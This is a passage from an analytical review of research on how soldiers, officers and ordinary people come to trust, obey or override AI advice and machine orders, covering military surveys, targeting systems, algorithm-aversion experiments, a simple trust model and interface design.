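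He presents the results as evidence about trust in AI for strategic decisions, but the scenario did not mention strategic advice. For the Modern War Institute, he described the same survey as a study of working with machines on the battlefield. He argues that officers probably use similar criteria for strategic and battlefield decisions, which is plausible but untested. In none of the descriptions did the machine give the officer orders, so the survey shows what officers want from machines that serve under them.

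In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 officer cadets at American universities. They trusted the technologies more than the senior officers did, and were more willing to accept a less accurate one, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. The difference could be due to age or to experience of command, since the senior officers are more likely to have had to answer for a mistake. Kahn and colleagues tested cadets on a task instead of asking about trust, and found that West Point cadets were better than comparable civilians at judging when to follow an algorithm.

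There is less evidence from other countries. Lushenko reports that senior British officers at a staff college weighed largely the same factors as his American sample. According to Lushenko, surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers described attitudes to AI in general but did not test what makes soldiers trust it.

### Soldiers who tried the weapons

*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a US Army survey of more than 130 soldiers who took part in field exercises. The soldiers answered online or straight after an exercise, and some had operated autonomous weapons. Opinions on lethal autonomous weapons ranged from refusing ever to use one to letting the AI identify, target and attack by itself. Soldiers were generally more comfortable with non-lethal tasks, such as surveillance and finding targets. They expected the machines to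 make their units more effective, but did not regard them as teammates or substitutes for human soldiers.

In written answers, soldiers said that a weapon would have to tell friend from foe with at least 90 percent accuracy, and some wanted 100 percent and no chance of friendly fire. On another questionnaire, only 22 soldiers answered a question about how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its report, and their average answer was lower, at 70 to 80 percent. If an AI's stated confidence is accurate, reports at 75 percent confidence are wrong a quarter of the time. The two sets of answers may still be consistent, because the confidence question covered every stage of an attack, and soldiers can accept more errors when deciding whether to look more closely than when deciding whether to fire.

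A companion project, described in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), followed 114 soldiers through six events, from a table-top war game to live fire. Soldiers used armed drones and four-legged robots with guns, and filled in questionnaires before training, after training and after using the weapons. At the live-fire event, 18 soldiers dropped training rounds from three drones until all three had broken. A robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it could adjust its sights and finish a round of practice.

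The researchers have not yet published results on trust from these events. They also found that their new questionnaire might not measure trust clearly, because some questions were confusing and the answers did not group together as expected. The breakdowns are still informative, because a soldier whose drone has just broken has an ordinary reason to distrust it. Soldiers in the opinion survey worried about batteries, bad weather and lost connections as much as about the AI's judgement. Surveys that describe an imaginary weapon with "maximum precision" omit these practical problems.

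### Centaurs, minotaurs and dogs

Military thinkers disagree about who will direct whom when soldiers and AI work together. The analyst Paul Scharre introduced the centaur model, named after the half-human, half-horse creature of myth. In a centaur team, people make the judgements, and machines contribute speed, sensors and firepower. Scharre's example is an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells with a radar-guided gun. The gun could work without supervision, but a human authorises each target to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces.

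Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect armies to use teams in which a machine makes the decisions and people carry them out. They call these minotaur teams, after the monster with a bull's head on a human body. They reason that AI has advanced faster at mental work than robots have at physical work. Software can already choose targets by combining data from drones, satellites and cameras, but robots struggle to load guns, cross mud or clear a building. They conclude that armies will find it easier to replace the officer who selects the target than the soldiers who carry the shells. Amazon's warehouses already work like this, with software telling people what to fetch and from where.

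Sparrow and Henschke also explain how a decision-support system could become a commander without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose a soldier's headset marks a figure as a threat. She knows that the software draws on far more sensor data than she has, and that it has usually been right. If she ignores it, she puts herself and her squad at risk. After many such cases, she stops questioning the advice, her comrades expect her to follow it, and eventually the army treats it as an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that Scharre's gun system is already a minotaur, because the person who authorises its targets is unlikely to contradict it.

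The drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues support one step of this argument, since people reversed most of their answers when a robot disagreed with them. TCAS is evidence against the idea that the whole process is automatic, because many pilots still respond to its orders late or wrongly, even though it too has better information than the people it directs and its orders have legal force. The argument also depends on the machine being right more often than the soldier when they disagree. A good overall record does not establish this, as the Patriot example showed.

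Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur can also depend on who is counted as part of it. Sparrow and Henschke point out that an AI squad leader would probably have a human officer above it, so the squad would be a minotaur inside a larger centaur. This would do little to reassure a soldier in the squad if the officer could not intervene in time.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, objects that the centaur model treats the machine as part of the human's body, even though an autonomous system may do things its operator did not intend. He suggests that soldiers treat such systems as a handler treats a military dog. A handler cannot see into the dog's mind, but she has trained with it and knows what frightens or distracts it. She decides when to let it off the leash, and she is responsible for what it does. Wood likewise wants soldiers to help train the AI systems they will use, try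 to make them fail, and help repair them after missions. He also holds that soldiers must stop a strike if they judge that it would endanger too many civilians.

Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A fault in shared software can affect every machine that runs it, whereas a dog's mistake affects one place. Soldiers can also become too attached to robots, and Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. Unlike a dog, which stays much the same from week to week, an AI system can change overnight with a software update, making a handler's experience misleading.

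No experiment has tested whether handlers would catch more errors than ordinary users. Practice with feedback might have shown the drone pilots that their robot's advice was worthless, but volunteers in the smoke experiment followed a robot they had seen fail. The handler model also fits a weapon that a soldier releases better than it fits software that tells her whom to attack.

### Approving targets

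Armies that use AI to find targets say that humans still approve each attack. That approval is a real decision only if the person has the time, the information and the freedom to say no.

The American system is the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps identify targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, 20 people in the army's 18th Airborne Corps used it before 2026 to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war with Iran, it reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it once took, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time.

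If 20 people really do the work of 2,000, each target gets about a hundredth of the staff time it used to. Officers could still have as long as before to judge each target, because much of the old work was collecting, copying and passing on information, which software could take over. But the people who did that work also had many chances to notice that something was wrong, such as an old photograph or a building with a new use. A commander who sees only the finished recommendation may have time to reject it but see no reason to, because such errors are no longer visible.

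The dispute over Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to search data on suspected fighters and recommend people as targets, centres on how long reviewers spent on each recommendation. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972*, citing intelligence officers, reported that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target. The army denied that it used the system to decide whom to attack and said that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that reviewers had only seconds are probably wrong. They attribute how Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

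If Kahn and colleagues are right, people still made an important decision, but earlier and for many targets at once. A commander who accepts every recommendation above, say, 90 percent confidence has decided how many mistakes to tolerate, which may leave little for the officer who later approves a single name to decide.

The number of recommendations that officers reject would not show whether they are really deciding. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 are wrong. A careful officer might reject exactly those 10, while a careless one might reject 10 at random and probably approve all the wrong ones. Both would have approved 99 percent. To tell them apart, somebody would have to investigate a sample of the approved and rejected targets afterwards, using evidence that did not come from the software.

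## How experience changes acceptance

An officer who has approved hundreds of targets proposed by software will probably judge the next one differently from the first. How her judgement changes depends on her experience, which may include any of four kinds: general familiarity with AI from using chatbots and reading the news, months of practice with this particular system, seeing it fail, and formal training in when to trust such systems. Some of these can make her more willing to accept the system's decisions, and others less.

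### Seeing a machine make mistakes

Early research suggested that experience with algorithms puts people off using them. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants played a university admissions officer and used real application data, such as test scores and essay quality, to forecast how well business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model built from the same data also made forecasts.

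In the first study, some participants made forecasts for 15 students and learned the true results, some watched the model make 15 forecasts, some did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's for all ten of the next students. Each forecast within five percentile points of the truth earned a dollar.

In five studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, with 2,367 participants in total, an algorithm made more accurate forecasts than humans did. Yet people who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, even if they had just seen it outperform the human. Pride in their own forecasts cannot fully explain this, because it also happened when the human forecaster was someone else. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.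 For example, a driver who takes a detour and arrives 20 minutes late will probably think little of it, but if her GPS had chosen the detour, she might stop using it.

Nobody can often predict a student's exact rank, so participants who watched the model work saw that most of its forecasts were at least slightly wrong. The studies are therefore better evidence about machines that make frequent, visible errors than about machines that work perfectly for weeks.

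People may prefer an algorithm's advice to a human's before they have seen any mistakes, as Logg and colleagues reported in 2019. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the admissions studies, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. This solution suits a machine that gives advice better than one that gives orders, because subordinates usually can't adjust orders.

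These findings suggest that people trust a machine until its first error. Later experiments fit this pattern less well. For example, nearly everyone in the smoke-filled building followed a guide robot they had just seen fail.

### Two decades of experiments

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results on how consumers respond to AI, from 76,142 participants over two decades. On average, people were slightly averse to AI (d = 0.21), an effect about as small as the gap between human and AI supervisors in the first salary experiment. Zehnle and colleagues argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it.

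*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies and 80,000 participants. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, it proposes that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task does not require attention to an individual's circumstances. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions. A third meta-analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, combines 287 results from over 119,000 people and also includes capability among the characteristics that affect acceptance.

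Experience can more easily convince people that a machine is competent than that it considers their needs. A good record may persuade truck drivers that the machine judges roads better than a human dispatcher does, but it will not persuade a driver with a bad back that the machine considered her back when it gave her the longest route.

These averages can't show how any one person changes with experience. Even if newer experiments found less aversion than older ones, that might only be because the machines have improved.

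### A month with a feeding robot

Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, studied experience with a single machine. They asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari holiday during which a robot fed their cat at home. Each simulated day, participants either went on safari, which meant watching a jungle video, or made a dull car trip to a village to check whether the robot had fed the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. If a participant was on safari on those days, the cat died.

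| | Before the trip | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 10) | 5.0 | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Average number of checks | – | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

The cat died for 58 percent of participants. Participants averaged 2.3 checks a week, or about one every three days if evenly spaced, which should have caught most failures of this length. Some people must therefore have checked much less often than average or left long gaps between checks.

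Before the trip, participants had seen customer reviews and a video of the robot preparing food, each either good or bad. At first, trust averaged 6.5 among those who had seen a good video and 3.5 among those who had seen a bad one. After a week of use, the averages were 7.6 and 6.8. Neither the video nor the reviews had a detectable effect on how many cats died. If an army shows recruits a machine's weaknesses only once, before they start using it, a few uneventful weeks may therefore undo most of the effect on their trust.

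After the failure, trust fell by more than half, but people checked only slightly more often. This small increase may understate how cautious they became, because some participants no longer had a cat to check on. The cat was imaginary, and the safari videos were more fun than the car trip, so participants may have taken risks they would not take with a real pet. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

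People lost confidence in the forecasting model after watching it work in the admissions studies, but people who watched the robot in this study gained confidence in it. This is probably because they saw the model make errors and the robot succeed. If so, confidence depends less on how much experience people have with a machine than on how many of its failures they see.

### A simple model of trust

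A simple model shows how successes and failures might add up. Let trust $T$ run from 0, meaning none, to 1, meaning complete trust. After each success, trust rises by a fraction $a$ of the distance left to 1. After each failure, it falls by a fraction $b$ of its current level:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} T + a(1-T) & \text{after a success} \\ T - bT & \text{after a failure} \end{cases}$$

Suppose that $a$ is 0.05 and $b$ is 0.30, so failures count for more. These values are purely illustrative. At a trust of 0.76, a success adds 0.012 and a failure takes away 0.228, which is 19 times as much. A machine that is right 95 percent of the time succeeds 19 times for every failure, so gains and losses cancel out, and trust settles near 0.76. In general, if $r$ is the machine's reliability, average trust settles at

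$$T = \frac{ra}{ra + (1-r)b}$$

At 80 percent reliability, this gives 0.40. Trust settles below the machine's reliability because failures count for more than successes. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, trust would match reliability and be perfectly calibrated. After one failure, a person's trust falls from 0.76 to 0.53, and it takes 13 successes in a row to recover. This fits the finding that people judge algorithms harshly for their mistakes.

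The model fits less well with evidence that reliable machines make people careless. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The model predicts that trust in an imperfect machine will, on average, stay below the machine's reliability, so the model must be leaving out something important.

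One omission is that people don't notice every failure. The safari tourists had to check to learn whether the robot had fed the cat, and they checked less as their trust grew. If a person notices only half of a machine's failures and takes the rest for successes, a machine that is 80 percent reliable looks 90 percent reliable to her.

| Machine's reliability | Trust if the person notices every failure | Trust if she notices half |
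|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The model also uses a single level of trust for every situation. If the truck driver has used her machine only in dry weather, the model has her trusting it just as much at her first snowy fork. This carryover is most extreme when the machine has never failed. Starting from 0.5, 50 successes in a row would raise trust to 0.96. One failure after that would still leave it at 0.67, and a driver under fire might not survive the further failures needed to correct it.

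The feeding robot also shows that trust may rise more slowly than the model predicts. If the first week's checks set the rate of increase, trust should have passed 8 out of 10 after two weeks and almost reached 9 after three, but it reached only 7.5 and 7.8. Some participants may have remembered that three good weeks cannot prove that a machine will never fail.

Falling trust may also have less effect on behaviour when a machine is in command. A tourist who distrusts the robot can check on it, and a forecaster can go back to her own estimates, but a soldier who has lost faith in a machine commander must either follow its orders or disobey them. Trust in a machine commander may also build more slowly, because its successes are harder to see than those of Auto-GCAS.

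### When a little knowledge makes people easier to sway

General familiarity with AI seems to have a less regular effect than practice. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and parts of the aircraft hidden.

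In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random. They also told participants either that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained or that its testing and training were still under way.

Horowitz and Kahn built an index of AI background from people's familiarity with AI (how much they had heard or read about it), their experience of programming and of using AI, and their knowledge, which they tested with a short quiz. The table shows the predicted switching rate after advice from the AI.

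| Type of background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were the easiest to sway. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand a subject. They argue that beginners distrust AI, people who know slightly more are impressed by it, and those who know a lot understand both its uses and its limits.

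There is little evidence for the right-hand end of the curve. The 16 percent for the combined index appears to be a prediction for a perfect score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above 0.9. At 0.9, the published equation gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for complete beginners. It is also unclear who is most at risk. In the raw data, switching peaked near the average score of 0.22, but the equation, which adjusts for age, country and other factors, puts the peak at about 0.42.

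Because some switches correct mistakes, the researchers also looked at whether people switched for the better. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the switches that followed the AI's advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. This is better evidence of calibrated trust than the curve, because it measures the quality of people's decisions.

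The researchers did not assign people different levels of familiarity with AI, so those who know a lot about it may differ in other ways that affect how they take advice. The survey also dates from 2022, when far fewer people had used chatbots. AI use has since risen, but Americans' trust in the information it provides stayed flat between Quinnipiac's 2025 and 2026 polls. If the curve still holds, soldiers given a short introduction to AI could be easier for a machine to sway than soldiers given none.

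### The cadets at West Point

West Point, the US Army's officer academy, gives all its cadets some training in AI. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft task to 236 of them in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Mean switching rate | 0.065 | 0.116 |
| Switching when the adviser had extensive testing | 0.085 | 0.117 |
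| Switching when testing was still under way | 0.046 | 0.114 |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public. They also took into account what they had read about the adviser's testing, while the public responded almost equally to both descriptions. But the researchers had decided at random when the advice would be right, so an adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than any other. The cadets were responding sensibly to a claim about the adviser rather than judging its advice.

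The paper's descriptive tables give higher switching rates, 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public. The tables leave out rounds without advice, about one in nine, but that can't explain a gap this large. The lower rates probably count switches after one type of advice as a share of rounds with either type. For the public, the lower rates of 0.121 for AI advice and 0.111 for human advice add up to 0.232, close to the 0.23 in the table. For cadets, they add up to 0.126, somewhat below 0.14. If so, the actual switching rates were about twice the lower ones, but the comparison between cadets and the public hardly changes.

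The 3.9 and 9.0 percent figures include rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the estimated rates of following its advice are 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as the public did (44.4 and 45.1 percent of rounds). This finding is doubtful, because they seem to have counted rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 1,560 easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed, and the published figure is 1,592. On that count, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and kept her answer would have rejected correct advice. If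 half of the advice was correct and the cadets were as accurate as in practice, 38 of every 44 supposed rejections would be cases of agreement. The two groups may therefore differ in algorithm aversion.

### Was it the training?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) draws a firmer conclusion than the study supports. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge they can't definitively prove that training made the difference. Horowitz, one of the researchers, told Defense One that the results suggest training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the average military.

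The cadets were also much better at the task, which could explain much of the difference between the groups. Guessing between two answers would be right half the time, so the public's 52 percent in practice suggests that many were guessing. A person who is guessing does no worse on average by accepting advice, even random advice, and has good reason to accept it from an algorithm that has supposedly been tested extensively.

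Skill might also explain why cadets paid attention to testing. In the nine-country survey, people with perfect practice scores switched about 20 percent of the time for a well-tested AI and 16 percent for one still being tested. Those with the lowest scores switched at about the same rate for both. So even without military training, people who can do the task may treat tested and untested advisers differently.

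Cadets still followed wrong advice less often after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, which is the best evidence that something besides skill was involved. But five practice rounds measure skill only roughly, since nearly one in five people who guessed every time would get at least four right. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill.

The difference in test dates is harder to deal with. The researchers tested every cadet in 2025 and every member of the public in 2022, so no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of West Point from the effect of three more years of public experience with AI. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task does not depend on knowing about technology and that the average person still knows little about AI. Both points are reasonable, but people who have since seen a chatbot confidently make a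 mistake might give less weight to an algorithm's advice about an aircraft.

The cadets were more sceptical than the public about AI's accuracy. Among the public, the share who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed. Among cadets, it was 7 points smaller. The difference could come from training, the extra three years, or the kind of person who goes to West Point. Neither AI background nor beliefs about AI helped predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for each person's group. If the training worked by teaching cadets about AI, AI background should probably have made some difference.

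The cadets also volunteered in return for a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey, so they may have been more conscientious than the average cadet or than people who answer online surveys. The experiment is good evidence that these cadets were harder to mislead, but weak evidence that AI training was the reason. A better experiment would give the training first to a randomly chosen half of an incoming class and test both halves in the same month.

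### Following the same people for longer

The month with the feeding robot was simulated, the aircraft task lasted minutes, and the median cadet finished the whole survey in 12 minutes. These studies can't show whether a soldier who doubts a machine in her first week would still doubt it after a year of good orders.

A US Army project questioned soldiers before and after they used armed drones and robots, but its results on trust are not yet out, and they will cover machines that soldiers operate rather than machines that give them orders. Researchers studying a machine leader would also need to record how often people carried out its orders, since soldiers might trust it less over time but obey it just as often.

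## How the interface changes acceptance

A designer can change a machine's interface overnight, whereas experience changes people's trust over weeks or months. The interface includes the machine's body and voice, the reasons it gives, any means of altering or refusing its instructions, and the steps a person must go through before acting on them. An interface that makes people accept more instructions helps only if the extra instructions are mostly good, but employers and armies may be tempted to choose it regardless.

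In an invented example, a machine gives a driver 1,000 orders, each telling her which of two roads to take when only one is open. She tries three interfaces. The first shows only an arrow. The second adds a friendly voice, and she accepts nearly every order. The third makes her read a road report before she turns, which lets her catch most of the machine's mistakes.

| Interface | Right orders accepted | Wrong orders accepted | Correct turns if the machine is right 80% of the time | Correct turns if it is right 50% of the time |
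|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain arrow | 85% | 60% | 760 | 625 |
| Friendly voice | 95% | 85% | 790 | 550 |
| Road report | 85% | 20% | 840 | 825 |

The friendly voice raises compliance without improving calibration. When the machine is right 80 percent of the time, the voice still produces better results than the plain arrow, because most of the extra orders people accept are correct. An experiment that used only a reliable machine, or measured only how much people trusted it, would therefore make the voice look like an improvement. To find out whether an interface improves calibration, researchers have to include wrong orders and count how often people accept them.

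### Bodies, faces and voices

Designers give machines names, faces and human voices to make them seem more social. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) cites evidence that such cues tend to raise trust and lower people's sense of risk, and warns that they can lead users to overestimate a machine's competence. A face on a navigation system gives a driver no information about whether its maps are up to date. If the face makes her more trusting, she will probably trust wrong orders more as well as right ones.

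The effect of human likeness on trust seems to depend on the machine's role. *The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao, 2025), which combined the results of earlier studies, found that human likeness affected trust more when the machine acted as a servant than when it worked as a collaborator, and more in remote interaction than when person and machine were in the same place. Neither role puts the machine in charge. Human likeness may matter even less in a superior, whose orders can require sacrifice, but the evidence doesn't show this. The result on remote interaction may be more relevant to command, because many orders would reach a soldier or driver through a headset or phone.

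Human likeness has had less effect on how people behave towards a machine than on what they believe about it. In the experiments that used the 100-point trust game, which involved 3,500 people in ten countries, a more human-like design made users see the AI as more human but did not consistently make them trust it more in practice. The results also differed between cultures. Likewise, describing an AI supervisor as emotional did not make people follow it more, and a humanoid body gave the drone robot no more influence than a talking box had.

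Human likeness can also put people off. According to the uncanny valley hypothesis, people like machines more as the machines become more human-like, until they look almost but not quite human and start to seem eerie. Study results differ on how general this effect is, and few studies have used robots that look very human.

*Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made strange requests, some of which meant damaging property or giving away information. People considered the erratic robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they were no less willing to do what it asked. A designer who tests a robot's manner with a questionnaire could therefore learn a lot about how people see the robot but very little about whether they will obey it.

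### Explanations and displays of confidence

An explanation, unlike a face, can help a person work out whether an instruction is right. In the agent-transparency model of Jessie Chen and colleagues, the interface shows what the system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. A dispatching program might show the truck driver that it is sending her north because a sensor has reported ice on the south road, and that her predicted arrival time is four o'clock.

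When a program gives a driver an order, it can also show her the destination, the sensor reading it used and the expected arrival time, each of which could expose a different mistake. She might notice that the destination is wrong, or know that the sensor has been broken since Tuesday. If she arrives later than predicted, she has seen the program fail. Without a prediction, a mistaken order may never look wrong. But the explanation helps only if she has time to think about it and knows something that the program doesn't.

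*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. It concluded that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often do not make decisions more accurate or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were too technical or too simple could strengthen trust in wrong answers, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

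In one of the experiments, radiologists examined mammograms with the help of heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they tended to make radiologists find disease that wasn't there, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest. The groups with and without heatmaps did not differ significantly overall, so this is weak evidence of harm, but other experiments in the review also suggest it. Vered and colleagues argued that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust, and Cabitza and colleagues found that explanations increased trust in the AI without making diagnoses more accurate.

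An explanation can mislead people because it usually includes only the evidence for the machine's answer. A machine might tell a driver to take the north road because there is ice on the south road. The ice may be real, but it is a bad reason to go north if the north road is under fire. The explanation gives the driver more reason to comply than an arrow alone would, but no better chance of discovering the mistake.

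More detailed explanations do not necessarily help. According to Romeo and Conti, one team found that complex explanations increased people's mental workload and made the information harder to process. Another found that people were most vulnerable to wrong recommendations when the explanations were very simple. Offering several formats did not significantly help people detect errors either.

The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also affects how they judge it. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw an AI system's strengths first relied on it more and made more mistakes, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underestimated what it could do. Explanations made users more confident in themselves but did not correct the bias from these first impressions. An army that introduces a machine commander by demonstrating its best work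 may therefore make its soldiers more likely to miss errors.

A confidence display is a simpler kind of explanation that shows the machine's estimated chance of being right. For the truck driver whose machine is blinded by snow, an accurate display would show when to rely on it and when to rely on herself. If it shows 90 percent in both snow and dry weather, she will follow the machine in snow too, and do no better overall than if she had ignored the display. A confidence display can therefore improve calibration only if the estimate drops when the machine is likely to be wrong.

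A machine that shows no doubt may be particularly persuasive. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated medical advice lower in quality when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but relied on it anyway. Romeo and Conti cite a suggestion that less expert doctors may trust AI advice too much because it lacks the signs of uncertainty that human advice often carries.

Showing people a machine's record does not reliably change their behaviour. Israelsen and Ahmed cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour did not match their ratings. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to correct how people use a machine, which designers can observe, rather than how much people say they trust it.

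### The power to change an instruction

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey measured how much more willing people are to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its answers slightly. In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. The researchers told them that a statistical model could make these predictions with an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

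Participants chose between using their own forecasts and using a model's. One group could not change the model's forecasts, another could move each one by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could overrule 10 of the 20. Only 32 percent chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, compared with 76 percent of those who could move each one and 73 percent of those who could overrule half.

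In the second study, 816 people did the same task online, with limits of 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. The size of the limit made no detectable difference. People didn't use all the control they had. Those who could move forecasts by up to 5 percentiles moved them by 2.6 on average, and those with a limit of 2 moved them by 1.3. They apparently wanted some say in the result but didn't need much.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with a different task, in which 280 people used the weather and the time of day to predict hourly bicycle rentals. The model's forecasts were off by about 80 bicycles on average, and some participants could adjust them by up to 50.

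| What people could choose | Chose it when they could not change it | Chose it when they could make small changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model of test scores, in the laboratory | 32% | 76% |
| Model of test scores, online | 47% | 68–71% |
| Model of bicycle rentals | 51% | 74% |
| Model of test scores, in a comparison with human forecasts | 46% | 69% |
| Another person's forecasts of test scores | 21% | 41% |

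The bottom row shows that the effect is not specific to machines. People were also more willing to commit to a stranger's forecasts if they could adjust them, and the increase was about as large as for the model's forecasts.

Bohlen and colleagues also showed about half of their participants graphs of how each feature, such as temperature or wind speed, affected the model's forecasts. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 63.9 percent of those who had seen the graphs chose it, compared with 60.2 percent of those who had not. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 18, so the experiment does not show that explanations are useless. It suggests, however, that control affects acceptance more than seeing the graphs once.

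Whether control also improves decisions depends on how many people would otherwise reject the machine. Let $u$ be the share of people who use it, $m$ the machine's average error, $h$ the average error of people who rely on themselves, and $d$ the error that adjustments add. The average error for the whole group is then

$$E = u(m + d) + (1-u)h$$

If letting people make adjustments raises the share of users from $u_0$ to $u_1$, it lowers the average error as long as

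$$d < (h - m)\left(1 - \frac{u_0}{u_1}\right)$$

In the last round of the third study in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who relied on the model were off by an average of 18.2 percentiles, compared with 24.5 for people who relied on themselves. If letting people adjust the model raises its use from 47 to 70 percent, as in the second study, their adjustments can add up to about 2.1 percentiles of error before the benefit disappears. Those who chose to adjust the model freely were off by 20.25, enough to cancel almost the entire benefit. Those who could adjust it by at most 10 percentiles were off by 17.9, slightly less than the model alone. This comparison is rough because it combines two studies and people in the third had chosen their own method. Still, a tight limit seems to achieve most of the increase in use with little loss of accuracy.

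This argument fails for a machine that people must obey. If everyone has to use it, $u_0$ and $u_1$ are both 1, so the right-hand side is zero and any adjustment that adds error makes the result worse. The third study tested something close to this arrangement by making half of the 818 participants use the model's forecasts unchanged in the first round. They were more accurate than those who could adjust the forecasts freely, but less satisfied.

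Still, a commander may have reason to care about satisfaction. In the second round, 30 percent of the people who had been able to make adjustments chose to use the model alone, compared with 12 percent of those who had been forced to use it. Some freedom early on may therefore make people more willing to give it up later. The difference could also have arisen because the people forced to use the model made no forecasts of their own, so they never learned how inaccurate their forecasts would be.

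A driver could leave ten minutes earlier than a dispatching program says, but many orders, such as an order to fire a weapon, leave no room for small changes. Designers could instead give people control before the orders begin. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that letting people choose which forecasting model to use can make them more satisfied and less inclined to alter its forecasts afterwards. People don't always choose the best model, but they often avoid the worst. Drivers might likewise choose between two dispatching programs at the start of a month and then follow the one they chose.

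Letting people change a model's predictions may make them less accurate. In the bicycle forecasting experiment, people who could make unlimited changes were off by 100 bicycles on average, compared with about 80 for the model. Bohlen and colleagues cite work by Sele and Chugunova, who found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to use automated decisions but made the decisions less accurate. However, 68 participants in the bicycle experiment beat the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its predictions. Some people can evidently improve on a machine, so limiting everyone's changes equally will also hold back those who are good at spotting its mistakes.

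### Designs that slow people down

Some interfaces are designed to make people think before they accept a machine's advice, an approach called "cognitive forcing". Romeo and Conti describe an experiment on it by Buçinca and colleagues. Some participants had to ask for the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some had to make their own decision before they could see it. Others received the recommendation straight away, with an explanation or a statement of how uncertain the AI was.

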